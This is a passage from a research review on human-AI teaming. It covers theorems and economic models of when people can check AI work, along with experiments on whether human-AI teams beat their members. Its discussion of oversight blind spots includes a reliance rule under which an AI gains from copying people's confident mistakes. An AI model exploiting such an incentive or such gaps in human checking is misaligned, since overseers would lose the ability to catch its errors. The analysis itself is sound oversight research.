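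The exception suits an AI whose mistakes are obvious to people. The model that Wilder and colleagues trained to complement pathologists partly fits this description, since its new errors fell on slides that pathologists almost always read correctly. The exception doesn't help with the errors that remain on hard cases. If a person is never certain on those cases, the safe rule never lets them override the AI, so the team is exactly as accurate there as the AI is. The team is still guaranteed to do no worse than the AI, but if the AI starts to fail on hard cases, the team will fail on them too.

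Swapping the roles, so that a person decides and the AI overrides only when it is certain, doesn't solve this. The guarantee then depends on the AI's certainty being justified, and checking that would require ground truth on hard cases. The theorem's standard of certainty is also stricter than the ordinary feeling of being sure. A person who feels sure but is wrong one time in fifty doesn't meet it.

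### Knowing how the errors overlap

Peng and colleagues identify two ways other methods of combining judgments can succeed. One is for the judges to err independently, as when a majority of jurors does better than any one of them. The other is to learn from past cases that record both judgments and the true outcome. Peng and colleagues recommend learning, because nobody can ensure that a person and an AI err independently.

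Byun and Wilder ask what a person can safely do without such records. In their model a forecaster knows how good her own forecasts are and can see how the AI's forecasts compare with them, but doesn't know how closely the AI tracks the truth. This is a realistic position for a scientist, who can ask a language model about a thousand experiments for almost nothing but has to run an experiment to learn its result. Byun and Wilder show that she can use the AI with a guaranteed gain only if

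shared error < AI's link to the truth × share of noise in her own signal

The first two quantities are covariances, which measure how strongly two things vary together. She has to assume the highest plausible value for the shared error and the lowest for the AI's link to the truth. If that link is at least 0.4 and a quarter of the variance in her signal is noise, the shared error has to stay below 0.1. If half the variance is noise, the limit rises to 0.2. So a good forecaster can tolerate very little shared error, while a poor one gains from almost any decent AI, which Byun and Wilder describe as a step towards automation. If the errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, some gain is guaranteed as long as the AI has a minimum link to the truth.

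This exact condition assumes that errors follow a bell curve, although a version of the result for opposed errors holds more widely. On a benchmark of questions about future events, the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters had a correlation of 0.96, and cautiously combining the two brought no measurable gain over the best use of the human forecasts alone. On 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the gain was under 3% of the squared error. Prompting the model to argue against the obvious view made that correlation negative and raised the gain to about 6%.

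Routing each case to the person or the AI requires even more knowledge. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a router must be calibrated finely enough to find the cases where each party is better. The more expert the person is, the finer the calibration must be. If a doctor relies on things the system can't observe, such as years of acquaintance with the patient, the router will probably misroute some cases however much data it has. Nalisnick and colleagues add that a router that needed to know everything about both parties would defeat its purpose, since it could make the predictions itself. Merging the two answers into one prediction usually loses much of what the person knew about their own reliability, because the person gives an answer without a probability.

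*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful result for teams that communicate. Two parties with different information exchange forecasts over several rounds, revising them each time, without showing each other the underlying evidence. Their final forecasts can be as accurate as those of the best model of a given type with access to both sets of evidence. The proof assumes that any useful pattern in the pooled evidence is at least weakly detectable from one party's evidence alone, and that both parties learn the right answer after every case.

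Without that trace, agreement can mean very little. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two tossed coins and have to forecast whether the coins show different faces. Both say 50%. They agree immediately, and exchanging more forecasts changes nothing, though together they have all the information needed to be certain.

### Making AI confidence easier to use

Calibrated confidence can also mislead a rational person. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational doctor who treats a patient at one level of confidence would also treat if she and the AI were both more confident. It proves that in some situations every policy that follows this rule does worse than the best possible policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated.

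For example, suppose an AI gives some patients a 60% chance of illness and others 80%, and is right on average for both groups. The doctor suspects illness in half of each group and doubts it in the other half. Among the patients she doubts are ill, 75% of those with the lower score are ill, but only 60% of those with the higher score. Among the patients she suspects are ill, the figures are 45% and 100%. If treatment is worthwhile above a 70% chance of illness, she should treat the doubtful patients with the lower score but not those with the higher score. Few doctors would discover this pattern, and some who did would not trust it.

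The remedy is to adjust the AI's scores so that the chance of illness never falls when the doctor's and the AI's confidence both rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this human-alignment, and show that calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve it. The doctor's best policy is then to say yes when the AI's score reaches a threshold that depends on her own confidence.

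In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show that human-alignment also makes the right policy faster to learn. They measure the total value lost over *T* decisions while someone is still learning. Without alignment, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*), where *H* is the number of confidence levels the person has and *B* is the number the AI has. With perfect alignment, a learner can keep the loss to about √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), which doesn't depend on *B*. One of their datasets, from a card game with 703 players, had 4 levels of human confidence and up to 13 of AI confidence. Alignment would reduce the learner's task there from judging up to 52 combinations separately to finding four thresholds.

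Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on records from that game and from four other tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster in seven of the eight settings, even though none was perfectly aligned. The results don't show whether people would learn faster too. The theorem also assumes that the AI doesn't change and that the learner sees the right answer after every decision, whatever the decision was. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it. In the cases that matter most for oversight, people may get no such feedback and have to judge the AI some other way.

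### Earning trust in one place and spending it in another

One thing people can always observe is whether the AI agrees with them. In the model of Amin and colleagues, reliance on unsure cases is one minus the rate of disagreement on confident cases, where people keep to their own judgment. The team's error rate is

team error = *A* + *M* + (*H* − *M*) × *D*

*A* is the person's errors on confident cases, and *H* and *M* are the errors that the person and the AI would make on unsure cases, all as shares of the total number of cases. *D* is the proportion of confident cases in which the AI contradicts the person. If *D* is zero, the person takes all the AI's advice on unsure cases, so the team makes only the AI's errors there. If *D* is one, the person ignores that advice.

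The last term links the two aims. With the earlier error rates on unsure cases, 40% for people and 5% for the AI, every ten points of extra disagreement add 3.5 points to the error rate on those cases. If the AI's error rate is 25% instead, the same disagreement adds only 1.5 points. So the better an AI is at correcting people, the more the team's error rate rises when the AI annoys them. Greater accuracy on unsure cases also helps less when people seldom adopt the AI's answers.

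A model with limited capacity can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting errors, because training for each aim moves its settings towards a different point. Close to the point of greatest agreement, further adjustment barely improves agreement but still worsens the model's performance on uncertain cases at a steady rate. Amin and colleagues prove that the performance lost for each extra bit of agreement therefore grows without limit as the model approaches that point. The proof covers models trained with logistic loss, a common loss function, and assumes that the two aims still require opposing adjustments near that point.

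Model capacity matters here, as it did for Wilder and colleagues. The remedy proposed by Amin and colleagues uses two models and shows the person the answer from whichever is more confident at its own task. Together, the two models still form one system that maps each case to an answer, so a single large model might learn to do the same if it could tell where people feel confident.

They tested the remedy on photographs of everyday objects, which people identify easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated human behaviour from the accuracy and agreement of real people in a pilot study of 500 images, and the team decisions followed the model's rule about reliance. Working alone, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

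| AI shown to the person | AI alone (%) | Team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Trained to complement people | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| One model trained for team performance | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Two models, chosen by their own confidence | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The two-model team outperformed the team with standard AI by 6.0 percentage points, a relative gain of 9%. It outperformed the team whose AI was trained for team performance by 4.2 points, a relative gain of 6%. The AI trained to agree made the team worse than people working alone, because people trusted it and adopted its mistakes about dogs. The two-model team did not achieve complementarity, because the two models together were more accurate without the simulated person, who would have done better to accept every answer.

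The reliance rule is a problem for oversight because it doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy in the cases where people rely on it. Suppose an AI agrees with people on 90% of the cases they are confident about, and its error rate on the cases they are unsure about rises from 5% to 50%. People would still adopt 90% of its answers on the unsure cases, and their own error rate there would rise from 8.5% to 49%, which is worse than the 40% they would have alone.

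An AI's agreement with people on cases where they are confident is some evidence about how it does on the rest, if the same fault would affect both. For example, a scanner that corrupts every image will make an AI contradict people on easy slides as well as hard ones, so a drop in agreement is a useful warning sign. Steady agreement rules out only faults that affect both easy and hard cases.

The rule also rewards an AI for copying people's confident mistakes. If people are right on 90% of the cases they feel confident about, a flawless AI will contradict them on the other 10%, and they will adopt its advice on only 90% of the cases they are unsure about. If the AI copies all their confident mistakes, they will adopt its advice on every unsure case. This copying does no harm in the model, because confident people never change their minds there. Real people sometimes do, and an AI that agreed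 with their mistakes would prevent those corrections.

How closely real people follow this rule is an empirical question. Amin and colleagues base it on earlier experiments, including work by Lu and Yin on people who get little feedback about an AI's performance. A person who regularly saw the right answers to cases they were unsure about could judge the AI much better by those answers than by how often it agreed with them.

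### When a team beats both its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out exact conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. They record whether the person's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The team then beats both members if and only if two things are true:

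- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, it is right more often than wrong (human correction).
- When it sides with the AI against the person, it is right more often than wrong (algorithmic correction).

The result's strength is that it follows almost directly from counting cases, without assuming that errors are independent or that anyone is calibrated. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains whenever it rightly sides with the person and loses whenever it wrongly does so, and the two conditions require the gains to outnumber the losses. Campagner and colleagues also give a version for teams that sometimes overrule an answer the person and the AI agree on. The basic version assumes yes-or-no questions, and checking any of the conditions requires ground truth.

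In three of seven sets of clinical data, some with simulated AI, doctors and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and their corrections did not improve on it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Their own counts suggest instead that the doctors were ready enough to override the AI but picked the wrong cases. In all four sets, doctors kept their first judgment in at least two thirds of disagreements. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans did this in 440 disagreements and were right in only 202.

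A successful complementing AI makes this selection harder. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person and the complementing AI disagreed on 41 of the 100 hard ones, and the AI was wrong in only 3 of those 41. For human correction to hold on these cases, the person must be about 13 times as likely to keep their own answer when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

Yet the whole team can satisfy both conditions without anyone managing this. The person in that example could keep their own answer on every easy case and adopt the AI's on every hard one. On easy cases, the person is right in about 71 disagreements and wrong in 17, so human correction holds. On hard cases, the AI is right in 38 of the 41 disagreements, so algorithmic correction holds too. The team makes 23 errors, compared with 58 for the person alone and 77 for the AI alone.

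This is an excellent result, even though the person has caught no AI errors on hard cases. If the AI later began to get half of the hard cases wrong, the team would make 68 errors and do worse than the person alone. Algorithmic correction would fail because the AI would be wrong in 30 of the disagreements on hard cases and right in only 20. The team's corrections would again all be on easy cases, so they would not reveal the change.

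## Economic models of tasks in which checking AI work is costly

Economists disagree about whether developers should build AI that does what people do. Brynjolfsson warns in *The Turing Trap* that human-like AI makes workers easy to replace, so they lose bargaining power to whoever owns the machines. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied that automating one person's task can make another person's skills more valuable. Satellite navigation, for example, replaced the street knowledge that London taxi drivers spent years memorising, which let people without it drive for a living. In 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson proposed steering development towards AI that makes workers' expertise more valuable. Gans has criticised that proposal too. The taxi example shows one difficulty with it, since the same tool can help some workers and harm others.

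This debate is mostly about wages and jobs, and the cost of checking the AI's work plays little part in it. The closest idea in the debate is human judgment. In a later model by Agrawal and co-authors, AI does the implementing while a person spots what could be improved and recognises a good result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object that someone able to recognise good work may not have time to check it all. A manager who can judge the output of one AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may be unable to judge the output of a hundred running at once.

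### Two costs for every task

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to check it is

cost to check = wage × delay before the outcome appears ÷ checker's experience

AI does the task if automating it costs less than the human wage. People check the result if checking costs less than the most anyone is willing to pay for it.

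Suppose the wage is 100, the checker's experience is 10 and the budget is 50, all in arbitrary units. A task whose outcome appears after one month costs 10 to check, and one whose outcome appears after 20 months costs 200. The checker can afford to check any task whose outcome appears in less than five months. If the checker's experience halves, every check costs twice as much and the limit falls to two and a half months.

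Catalini and colleagues count delay as a cost because whoever approves the work is liable for it until the outcome appears, even if nobody has to watch it in the meantime, as with a ten-year investment. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. The formula therefore suits work that people check by waiting for the outcome. It suits a long mathematical proof badly, because checking a proof requires reading it, which may take a specialist months.

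The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues say that chatbots and short pieces of code spread early because users could check the output in seconds. One of their examples of runaway risk is an automated hedge fund that earns steady returns while building up a danger that appears in none of its figures. Their runaway risk zone is close to what this report calls an oversight blind spot, but they define it by what people can afford to check, not by whether people would notice an error.

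A firm may rationally use AI without checking its work, even when checking would be worthwhile for society. Suppose a check costs 100 and would catch any error, the AI errs 5% of the time, and an error does 10,000 of damage, of which the firm pays 1,000. Checking would save the firm 50 on average, so it doesn't check, although checking would prevent an average of 500 in total damage. If the firm were liable for the full damage, checking would save it 500 on average, more than the check costs. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason.

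### What the gap leaves out

The central quantity in Catalini and colleagues' model is the measurability gap, the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people minus the share that people can afford to check. They treat a larger gap as a sign of greater risk.

The gap can mislead because it compares two totals without considering whether they cover the same tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI is cheaper at 60 and people can afford to check 60, so the gap is zero. If these are the same 60 tasks, people can check everything the AI does. If only 30 are the same, the gap is still zero, but the AI does 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check, while people keep doing 30 tasks that they could have afforded to check if the AI had done them.

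Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the risk comes from the tasks AI does unchecked, but their equation for how far AI drifts from what people intend still uses the gap. The two measures agree in the limit where AI does everything. Short of that, the overlap between the tasks AI does and the tasks people can check matters a great deal for the choice between imitation and complementing. Two AI systems could take over equally many tasks and leave the same gap, even if one did mostly tasks people can check and the other mostly tasks they can't.

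### Losing the people who can check

The model also includes an argument that automation will eventually leave fewer people able to check. People build up experience by doing routine work or by practising, and they lose a constant fraction *d* of it each year:

yearly change in experience = time on routine work + time on practice − *d* × experience

If nothing changes, experience settles at the total time spent on work and practice, divided by *d*. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on practice, and a tenth of experience fades each year. Experience then settles at 6. If AI takes over most of the routine work, leaving people to spend only a tenth of their time on it, experience falls towards 2, and checking any given task eventually costs three times as much. Experience would still be about 3.5 after ten years, so a firm could save money on junior staff for a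 long time before it ran short of senior ones.

Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is evidence about the number of beginners, but showing that people who use AI lose skills would take separate evidence.

In this version of the model, an hour of practice builds as much experience as an hour of work. People could therefore keep their experience at 6 by spending half their time on practice, which would use exactly the hours that AI had freed. But someone has to pay for that practice. A trainee lawyer who drafts real contracts covers part of the cost of her own training, which she can't do by drafting contracts that nobody will sign. A fuller version of the model counts unrealistic practice for less and treats formal education as a complement to doing the work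 rather than a replacement for it.

The equation also assumes that people learn nothing from checking, which seems too pessimistic. Suppose the people in the example spend their remaining time, 40% of the total, on oversight, and learn half as much from an hour of it as from an hour of work. Their experience would then fall from 8 to 4, a loss of half instead of two thirds. How much people learn probably depends on whether they later find out if their verdicts were right, and they are unlikely to find out on the tasks with the longest delays.

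When experts correct an AI's work, each correction gives the AI's developer a training example, which lowers the cost of automating future tasks. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", because experts help to make themselves replaceable. The same records can also make later checking cheaper, because future checkers can compare new work with past cases whose outcomes are known.

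An AI trained to complement people would affect their experience differently from one that takes over routine work. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a hospital that gives the AI the 100 hard cases takes away only a tenth of its doctors' work, and junior doctors can still learn from the 900 easy cases. But everyone stops practising on hard cases, and practice on easy ones may not prepare doctors well for checking the AI's work on hard ones. The economic model can't represent this because it includes only one kind of experience.

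### Whether the gap has to widen

Catalini and colleagues study the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can check. The first share rises with computing power until it reaches 100%. The second depends on people's experience, wages, the delay before outcomes appear and the checking budget. They prove that if computing power grows and those four factors stay the same, the gap widens until AI can do every task cheaply. After that, it widens only if people's capacity to check declines. This result is more conditional than their claim that the gap is "structurally destined to widen".

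Catalini and colleagues take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they don't estimate any of the model's equations from data, so the model can't show how fast the gap is widening, or whether it is widening at all. Their policy proposals would change quantities that the argument holds fixed. Liability raises the budget, practice adds to experience, and better monitoring tools shorten the delay. AI might also shorten the delay, for instance by writing a proof in a form that a computer can check at once.

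Training more experts, one of these remedies, may not make checking cheaper. Greater experience lowers the cost of each check in the core model, where the wage is fixed, but raises it in an extension where pay rises more than in proportion to experience. If pay grows with experience to the power 1.5, doubling a checker's experience multiplies their pay by about 2.8 and raises the cost of each check by about 41%. Training more experts might still help by making them less scarce and bringing their pay down, but the model would have to include a labour market to show this.

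Having AI check AI would be the cheapest way to close the gap, since its cost also falls with computing power. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, because if the two systems share blind spots, more of the work will appear to be checked while its quality declines. They model this with a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume is much greater than one. That may be right for two copies of the same model, but the penalty could be very different for two systems that work in different ways, and researchers can measure it.

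Their account of alignment, meaning how far an AI does what people intend, rests on another unmeasured quantity. Oversight maintains alignment and the gap erodes it, so that alignment settles at

time on oversight ÷ (time on oversight + drift rate × gap)

With a gap of 0.4 and a drift rate of 1, spending a tenth of human time on oversight keeps alignment at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while spending half keeps it at 0.56. If the drift rate is only 0.1, spending a tenth keeps it at 0.71. An AI that behaves well without supervision therefore needs much less oversight. Nobody knows the right drift rate, and it could differ greatly between AI systems.

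### Workers who choose how much to check

AI work can also go unchecked when checking is feasible, if the person responsible gains too little from doing it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The employer sees only whether the task succeeded.

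In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The AI is free to use. Doing the task by hand takes effort that depends on the worker's speed, and I assume here that this effort subtracts 2.5 from the worker's payoff.

Checking takes effort too, and it catches

share of AI errors caught = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × checking ability × effort)

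The first bit of effort therefore catches the most errors. A unit of effort costs the worker 1. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's effort costs. Each worker does whatever is best for themselves:

| Worker | AI errors caught (%) | Tasks done right (%) | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any worker, without AI | – | 75 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
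| Checking ability 0.1 | 0 | 65 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checking ability 0.3 | 23 | 71 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Checking ability 0.47 | 38 | 75 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Checking ability 1 | 58 | 80 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Every worker gains from having the AI, including those whose work gets worse. The weakest checker understands the AI correctly but delegates without checking, because checking would catch too few errors to be worth the effort. Delegating saves 2.5 units of work but leads to ten more failures in every hundred tasks. Checking becomes worthwhile at an ability of about 0.18, but the worker gets more tasks right with the AI than by hand only above about 0.47. Between those two levels, an employer could correctly confirm that the worker checks the AI's output even though the work is worse than before.

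A more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose a fast worker needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand and has a checking ability of 0.05. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the worker prefers to delegate without checking, and the success rate falls to 70%.

Huang and colleagues consider paying workers to check AI output when the employer can observe the checking. A reward of 0.2 for each unit of effort lowers the ability level at which AI starts to improve the work from about 0.47 to 0.37. This assumes that the employer can tell real checking from pretense, such as a reviewer keeping the document open for ten minutes without reading it.

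The model assumes that checkers sometimes miss an AI error but never reject a correct answer. Real reviewers do reject correct answers, and in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, these false alarms greatly outnumbered the AI errors that the reviewer caught on hard cases. Including false alarms in the model would make checking less valuable and the damage from unchecked delegation relatively smaller.

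Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to one radiologist's readings of 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the radiologist was right on 17 cases and the AI on 14. With the AI, the radiologist was right on 15 and took about a third less time. This resembles the model's pattern of faster but slightly worse work. But the estimate that the radiologist caught about 9% of the AI's errors rests on a difference of one case, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

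### One check for several steps

Most jobs consist of several steps, and people don't have to check each one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies "AI chains", runs of steps in which an AI passes its output from one step straight to the next. A person gives the instructions and reviews only the result of the last step. If the AI fails at any step, the person has it start again.

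Suppose an analyst has to fetch some data and write a report. Each attempt by the AI takes 10 minutes of the analyst's time, for instructions and review, and the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time. Fetching the data takes the analyst 5 minutes by hand and 11 on average with the AI. Writing the report takes 50 minutes by hand and 11 on average with the AI. If each step goes to whoever is faster, the work takes about 16 minutes. But if the AI does both steps in a chain, each attempt needs only one review. The AI gets both steps right 81% of the time, so the chain takes about 12 minutes on average, and it is faster to have the AI fetch the data even though the analyst is better at that step.

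This undermines the usual economic argument for giving each task to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. It also gives firms a reason to remove human checks, even when each check is cheap and the person is good at it, because a review in the middle of a chain takes extra time and the final review is needed anyway.

The order of the steps then matters as much as their difficulty. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs in which AI always gets half the steps right and nearly always gets the other half wrong. An AI attempt takes one unit of time, and a step done by hand takes five. With ten steps in alternating order, a person reviews the AI five times and does five steps by hand, for a total of 30 units. If the five steps AI gets right come first, one review covers them all, which eliminates four of the five reviews but only reduces the total to 26 units.

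In the model, checking only the final report loses nothing, because that review detects every failure in the chain. This is a strong assumption, since a report based on the wrong data may read just as well as one based on the right data. Suppose the analyst catches every badly written report but only half of the well-written ones that rest on an earlier mistake. Then about 5% of the reports the analyst accepts are wrong when there is one hidden step, and about 16% when there are three, even though the AI is just as reliable at each step and the analyst is just as careful.

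Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in a database of about 18,000 tasks from 872 US occupations. They counted a task as done by AI if it appeared with a usable label in Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude, as about 13% of tasks did. Another language model put each occupation's tasks into a plausible order. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task just before it was, and the same held for the task just after. When they compared only tasks within the same detailed type of work activity, the difference fell to 4 or 5 points.

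That remaining effect is fairly good evidence that neighbouring steps matter. If it only reflected keen AI users being concentrated in some occupations, it should also appear for tasks two steps away, and it doesn't. But Demirer and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and they relied on a language model to estimate the order of the tasks, though other ways of prompting it gave similar results. Runs of AI tasks also averaged only 1.45 steps. The data support the prediction that AI use spreads to neighbouring tasks. Above all, though, they don't show whether anyone reviewed the output between two steps, so whether checks disappear as AI use spreads remains unknown.

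### Not knowing where the AI is reliable

In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker knows how accurate the AI is, as do the firms in Demirer and colleagues' model when they plan a chain. In practice, an AI can answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users who know how good the AI is on average but can't tell how good it is on the question in front of them.

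Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the AI can answer, and between them it has to guess from the nearest pylons, so long spans are weak. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who would accept an average of up to 6 metres should not cross, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. In the full model, the pylons stand at random, and the average span that users experience is exactly twice the average span of the bridge.

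Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average length of the span under a walker's feet falls to 3.4 metres, and the cautious person now crosses. The long spans still take up 80% of the walk. They also still account for about 94% of the total expected error, because a longer span is weaker and takes longer to cross. So a larger model makes fewer errors, but users still don't know where those errors are.

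Users who know where the AI is reliable do better, because they can use it for those tasks and avoid it for others. This knowledge is most valuable while the AI is too unreliable to use blindly. Gans finds that it adds less once the AI is good enough on average that people will use it anyway. For oversight, this means that users have less reason to find out where the AI is weak just as they begin to rely on it everywhere. They can also learn its weak spots from experience, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

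This model represents checking only through the user's tolerance for error, which is higher if the stakes are low or errors are easy to catch. The placement of the pylons is also unrelated to what people know. An AI trained to complement people would have its pylons where people know little, and users there would find it especially hard to tell a short span from a long one.

### What follows for an AI that complements people

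In these models, an AI gets a task because it is cheaper, because it saves the worker effort or because it does the steps before and after, not because people do the task badly. This weakens the first premise of the worry about oversight, that complementing people moves AI work to the cases they do badly, as a description of what firms will do. Firms may well give AI the tasks that people do competently but expensively. The worry remains, however, because people can also lose track of the AI's errors on those tasks, such as the data fetching that the analyst in the chain knew how to do.

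The model of Catalini and colleagues gives some support to the second premise, that people are bad at checking tasks they are bad at doing. In that model, the experience that makes checking affordable comes from doing the work. In the model of Huang and colleagues, speed at a task is separate from ability to check it, so someone can be slow at the task but good at checking it. But their model contains another reason why people might not check tasks they do badly. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, so finding the error is worth less if the worker will probably get the task wrong too.

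The earlier example of 1,000 cases shows how strong this effect can be. On hard cases, the person is right 60% of the time and the complementing AI 95%. With the payoffs and effort costs used above, checking is worthwhile only for someone with an ability of about 1.7 or more, far above the strongest worker in the table. So nobody checks, which is a good decision because relying on the AI raises success from 60% to 95%. On easy cases, where the person is right 98% of the time and the AI 92%, a worker with an ability of 1 does check, and catches about a quarter of the errors. The worker therefore checks only the cases where the AI's errors are more common and easier to correct.

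Suppose the AI starts to get half of the hard cases wrong. If the same worker knew this, they would start checking, catch 59% of the errors and get 68% of the hard cases right. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate more without checking. A worker who still believed the AI was 95% accurate would keep delegating without checking and get only 50% of the hard cases right, fewer than they would by hand.

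## Experiments on whether human-AI teams outperform their members

In Huang and colleagues' model, workers decide whether to check an AI's output by weighing the effort against the payoff. In experiments that test how well real people use an AI, they usually do better with it than without it, but worse than if they had left the task to whichever of the two is better at it.

### A hundred experiments from 2020 to 2023

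Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from 5,126 search results. Each paper had to report an original experiment and give the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. This rule excludes the many studies that never test the AI alone, and any task that people and AI can only do together.

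Each result is given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 74th percentile without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

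The gain of 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people. The loss of 0.23 may also be slightly exaggerated, because the party that scored higher in an experiment was sometimes just luckier, and the team was then compared with a score raised by luck.

The results depended heavily on who was stronger alone:

| Team compared with | All experiments | People stronger than AI | AI stronger than people |
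|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.46 | +0.74 |
| The better party alone | −0.23 | +0.46 | −0.54 |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the results in the table can be explained without it. People gained from the AI in both groups, and they gained more when it was stronger. Any gain counts as beating both members when people are stronger than the AI, because the two rows then make the same comparison. When the AI is stronger, people have to gain more than the full difference between their performance and the AI's to beat it.

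One experiment in the sample used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds improved from 81% to 90% with the AI. The AI raised accuracy more on hotel reviews (14 points versus 9), but only the bird teams were more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

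The right-hand column matters most for an AI that complements people. Such an AI may be weaker than people overall, but it is stronger on the cases it was trained for, and a person with the final say on those cases will usually make the result worse than the AI's own. A person had the final say in over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is still almost completely uncertain whether dividing the work helps.

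Teams performed 0.27 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better on creative tasks such as writing or making images. The gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task.

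Average accuracy is also a poor measure when a few errors cause most of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people in the process can be worthwhile if they catch rare but very damaging mistakes, even if their involvement lowers average accuracy.

### Newer models, similar results

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to expect better results with newer ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

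The improvement didn't last. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis that extends it to generative AI, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The interval for that shortfall, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps with the earlier one, so teams haven't clearly got worse, but there is no sign of a gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people contributed anything that the AI lacked.

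The advantage in creative work is uncertain too. Fortune (2025) describes a study of beauty product advertisements by business professors at New York University and Emory University. The most effective advertisements were made entirely by AI, which raised click-through rates by 19%. They outperformed advertisements that human experts made and AI then edited. This is a single study of one product type, and a team in which people edited the AI's work might have done better.

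*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that comparing average scores with and without AI can't explain why a team succeeds or fails. To learn why, researchers have to observe how people combine an AI's answer with what they already know.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, had learned only from X-rays, so only the radiologists could use the clinical history.

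In the largest of three designs, 159 radiologists read 15 different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs showed how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed after seeing the AI's prediction.

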